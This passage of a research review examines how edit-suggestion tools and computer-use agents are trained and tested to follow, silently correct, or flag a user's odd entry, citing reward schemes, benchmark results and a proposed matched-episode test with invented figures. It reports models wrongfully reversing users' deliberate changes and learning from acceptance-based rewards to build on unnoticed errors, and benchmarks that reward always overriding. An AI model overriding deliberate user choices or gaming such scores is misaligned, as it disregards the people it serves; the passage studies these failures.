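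All of ReRail's training examples also begin with an error, so they can't teach a model to leave alone an odd-looking entry that turns out to be right. Deleting the hints could make this worse in some cases. In ReRail's tasks, the evidence of the error is somewhere on the computer, and a model can learn to look for it. If a developer made pay-box examples in the same way, but without a document showing the applicant's deductions, the model would learn to assume an error it had no way to find.

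Too many examples of recovery can also do harm. Bu and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 steps and varied the share in which an agent reflects on an error. Success on ordinary desktop tasks peaked at 21.4%, when these steps made up 10% of the total. When they made up 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with none. In some failed runs of their main models, the agent wasted its limited steps on needless reflection. ReRail used only recovery runs and still improved ordinary performance, possibly because each run also contains all the normal work needed to finish the task.

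### Teaching next-edit tools to stay silent

Next-edit tools have to learn when not to suggest an edit, but the examples in early research didn't teach this. Lu and colleagues removed commits with unrelated edits from their training data. Every case in their test had a next edit to predict, so a model that always suggested an edit would not have lost points for it.

GitHub found a related weakness in its own training. Examples of good edits show a model what to suggest, but they can't explicitly teach it what makes a suggestion bad. GitHub therefore added reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring ones.

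The code editor company Cursor describes a simple score of this kind. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if they reject it, and silence earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only when p is above 25%. This is Horvitz's threshold, C / (C + B), with C at 0.25 and B at 0.75. Cursor's actual score is more complicated, and also takes account of the suggestion's size.

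The score depends on whether the programmer accepts the suggestion, not on whether it is right. If a programmer has typed a wrong line and accepts a suggestion that builds on it, the model earns 0.75 for carrying the error forward. If they reject a correction because they haven't noticed the mistake, the model loses 0.25. A tool that learns only from acceptance will therefore tend to build on errors people haven't noticed.

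In *NES*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with explicit examples of when not to edit. They recorded programmers' edits at the Chinese company Ant Group and had a language model judge whether each edit followed from the ones before. If it did, it became a "do" example, which taught their model to predict it; otherwise it became a "keep" example, in which the right output was no change.

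On the test's keep cases, where the right choice was to make no edit, Claude 4, since superseded, made no edit only 14.7% of the time. The small model that the team later deployed did so 88.5% of the time after training on the examples. Raising the share of keep examples from 10% to 60% increased the rate of correctly making no edit from 89.1% to 96.5%, but it made the model less useful, as the rate of exactly right edits fell from 22.1% to 17.3%. Chen and colleagues settled on a 20% share.

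They then added reinforcement learning, which made the model suggest more:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the right place for the next edit | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| Correctly suggested no new place | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| Wrote exactly the right edit | 24.6% | 27.7% |
| Correctly made no edit | 88.5% | 86.3% |

Chen and colleagues call the loss of restraint minor and accept it, because programmers in practice make changes more often than they stop. But needless suggestions of a new place rose from 10.6% of keep cases to 18.4%. The score for choosing a place was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so it penalized a needless suggestion no more than a missed one. A developer who thinks interruptions are worse than missed suggestions could penalize needless suggestions more heavily.

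A keep example marks only a point where the programmer's next edit was unpredictable, so it made sense for the assistant to stay silent. It doesn't cover edits that looked wrong but were deliberate.

The Roll-back test in *Diff Diffusion*, which counts wrongful reversals of the user's latest change, comes closer to that. The results depended on the training:

| Training | Right edits | Correct silence | Wrongful reversals |
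|---|---|---|---|
| Past code changes only | 41.8% | 89.2% | 7.0% |
| Plus examples of next edits | 49.2% | 89.2% | 9.5% |
| Plus pairs of right and wrong edits | 49.2% | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Plus reinforcement learning instead of pairs | 50.0% | 96.4% | 10.0% |

The version trained with reinforcement learning was the best at both editing and staying silent, but it also reversed the most changes. Its score depended on whether the final code matched the target, and it lost points only for repetition. The version trained on pairs had seen some of the model's own wrong edits next to the right ones, which may have taught it to leave recent changes alone. The differences are small, though. The figures move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 cases, so 10.0% and 7.5% would be only five cases apart. The problem can be far more serious, as with Mercury-Coder, another company's model, which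 reversed 52.5% of the changes.

The Roll-back test has the opposite bias from SWE-Touch, because a model that never reverses the user's changes would get a perfect score.

### Rewards for finishing and rewards for asking

Many agents receive a reward for finishing the task correctly. Whether this teaches them to follow the person or correct them depends on the practice cases. Suppose an assistant practises on 100 forms with gross pay in the net pay box and earns a point for each form that ends up right. It can't tell which entries are errors, but it knows the right figure for those that are.

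If 75 of 100 entries are errors, always correcting earns 75 points and always following earns 25, so the assistant learns to correct people even when they are right. If only 25 are errors, the scores are reversed, and it learns to repeat people's errors. Always flagging earns 100 points if a simulated person answers truthfully. If nobody answers, the entries stay as they were, and flagging earns no more than following. The assistant will therefore learn to flag only if someone responds during its practice.

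It also needs a reason not to flag everything. A penalty of 0.05 points per flag, matching the pay-box figures used earlier, would leave flagging with 95 points in this example and still discourage questions about entries that are almost certainly fine.

Several teams have designed rewards for asking. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives a model these scores when a question lacks information it needs:

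| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about none of the missing points | −0.8 |
| Asks about at least one missing point | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Gives a right answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

These scores discourage both guessing and endless questions. But they apply to queries that the researchers made incomplete, so on their own they can't teach a model to recognise when it doesn't need to ask.

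*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead rewards a question for the information it gains, measured as the logarithm of a ratio between two likelihoods. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reply raises the chance of a right result from 25% to 100%. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. A reply that raises the chance from 98% to 100% scores only 0.02. A measure like this would favour asking an applicant about deductions over asking whether they typed what they meant to. The method also has a bonus connected with ambiguous queries, but a model gets no bonus for not asking about a clear query.

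A model trained to ask better questions can also need fewer of them. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which missing facts most affect success in software tasks and which questions simulated users could answer. They then rewarded a small model for asking answerable questions about the facts that mattered most. It helped resolve as many incomplete bug reports as GPT-5, since superseded, with 41% fewer questions.

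An agent may need more than one way to involve the person. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent with two separate actions for this. The agent can ask a question when an instruction is ambiguous and then continue, or it can stop at a critical screen, such as a payment or a deletion, and hand control back to the user with the information they need to decide. The developers use examples to teach the agent when to use each action and when to carry on alone.

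All of these methods deal mainly with gaps in what the agent knows or may do. The pay box has no visible gap, since it already contains a figure. *IACM-RL* (2026) comes closer to the problem by penalising an agent that acts on a user's old value after the user has replaced it. The agent loses 0.5 points for each such reversal, 0.8 for inventing a value, and 1.0 for acting when it should have asked. The penalty for reversals would protect a user's typing error just as much as a deliberate change.

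Tests of asking have improved too. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides several obstacles in a task and scores an agent's questions with Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that address a real obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacles that the agent asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions to cover 5 obstacles has perfect recall but only 10% precision, so its combined score is 18%. An agent that asks 4 questions, each about a different one of the 5 obstacles, scores 89%. Real people lose patience, but the simulated person in this test always answers a relevant question correctly, however many questions the agent has already asked.

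### A test with matched episodes

A sound test has to show an assistant the same action done for different reasons. The design below is a new proposal that combines parts of existing tests. It has no results yet, and its figures are invented.

Each episode has three versions. In all of them, someone has typed their gross pay in the net pay box and asked the assistant to finish and submit the form. Only a document elsewhere on the computer differs:

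- **Error:** a recent payslip shows tax and other deductions.
- **Deliberate choice:** a recent payslip shows that gross and net pay are equal.
- **Undecidable:** there is no payslip, and the entry is wrong in half of these cases.

A coding episode could work the same way. The user lowers the free-shipping threshold from 100 to 50, and the team's notes contain a memo setting the threshold at 100, a new policy setting it at 50, or nothing on the subject.

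The scoring uses the earlier pay-box figures. Submitting an error does 100 units of harm, a false correction does 150, and a flag takes 5 units of attention. An assistant that reverts replaces the entry silently and knows the right net figure. The table also includes an assistant that looks for the payslip and flags the entry unless the payslip shows it is right:

| Assistant | Error | Deliberate choice | Undecidable | Average harm |
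|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Always reverts | 0 | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Always flags, first session | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always flags, later session | 55 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Checks, then flags, first session | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Checks, then flags, later session | 30 | 0 | 17.5 | 15.8 |

Always reverting has the highest average harm, but it would get a perfect score on a test made only of errors, because only the first column would count. It would even beat the assistant that checks the payslip and tells the person. SWE-Touch and OS-RecoveryEval both consist only of errors, and the ReRail variant that reset earlier work indiscriminately shows that a model can gain from this in practice. With these figures, always reverting beats always following whenever more than 60% of the episodes are errors, so a benchmark's designer can change which of the two scores better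 by changing the mix of episodes.

The later sessions account for people learning from false alarms. In the first session, people read every flag and answer correctly. In later sessions, the share of flags they read equals the share of earlier flags that pointed to a real error. This is 50% for the assistant that always flags and 75% for the one that checks first.

Real people won't follow such a simple rule, so researchers running a full test should bring the same participants back over several weeks and record how many errors they still catch. The test should also include plenty of work with nothing odd in it, because errors are much rarer in daily use than in this table.

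Reversibility changes the ranking again. Suppose the form stays open and the applicant will review it, so that either kind of wrong figure takes only 4 units to fix. Always following and always reverting then do an average of 2 units of harm, while always flagging still does 5. This assumes that the applicant spots the wrong figure, which is less likely if the assistant replaced it without telling them. If nine episodes in ten are of this kind and people read every flag, the averages are:

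| Assistant | Average harm |
|---|---|
| Always follows | 6.8 |
| Always reverts | 9.3 |
| Always flags | 5.0 |
| Follows, but flags before a step that can't be undone | 2.3 |

The test also needs clear rules about what counts as a flag. Before submitting the form, the assistant should have to name the entry and give a reason the person can check. A doubt in its private reasoning shouldn't count, because the person never sees it.

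An average may not show whether an assistant used the evidence, so the results should also compare versions of the same episode. Suppose one assistant replaces 80% of mistaken figures and 75% of deliberate ones. The 5-point difference shows that it mostly corrects by habit. An assistant that replaces 60% of mistaken figures and 5% of deliberate ones corrects fewer errors but is much better at telling the two apart.

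The designers should also run the test with the payslips removed. An assistant that can still tell the versions apart must be relying on an accidental clue, such as more confident wording whenever the user is wrong. Wen and colleagues found a similar flaw in tests of mistake detection when a rule that didn't use the video got a perfect score.

Developers could train assistants on matched episodes too, if they keep separate ones for testing. ReRail already records the correct value at every stage of a task. Its software could leave an agent's odd entry in place and change the source record to agree with it, which would turn an example of an error into one of a sound choice.

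Episodes from real work would be more convincing than constructed ones but harder to label, because the researchers would have to check the facts behind each entry and ask the person about it.
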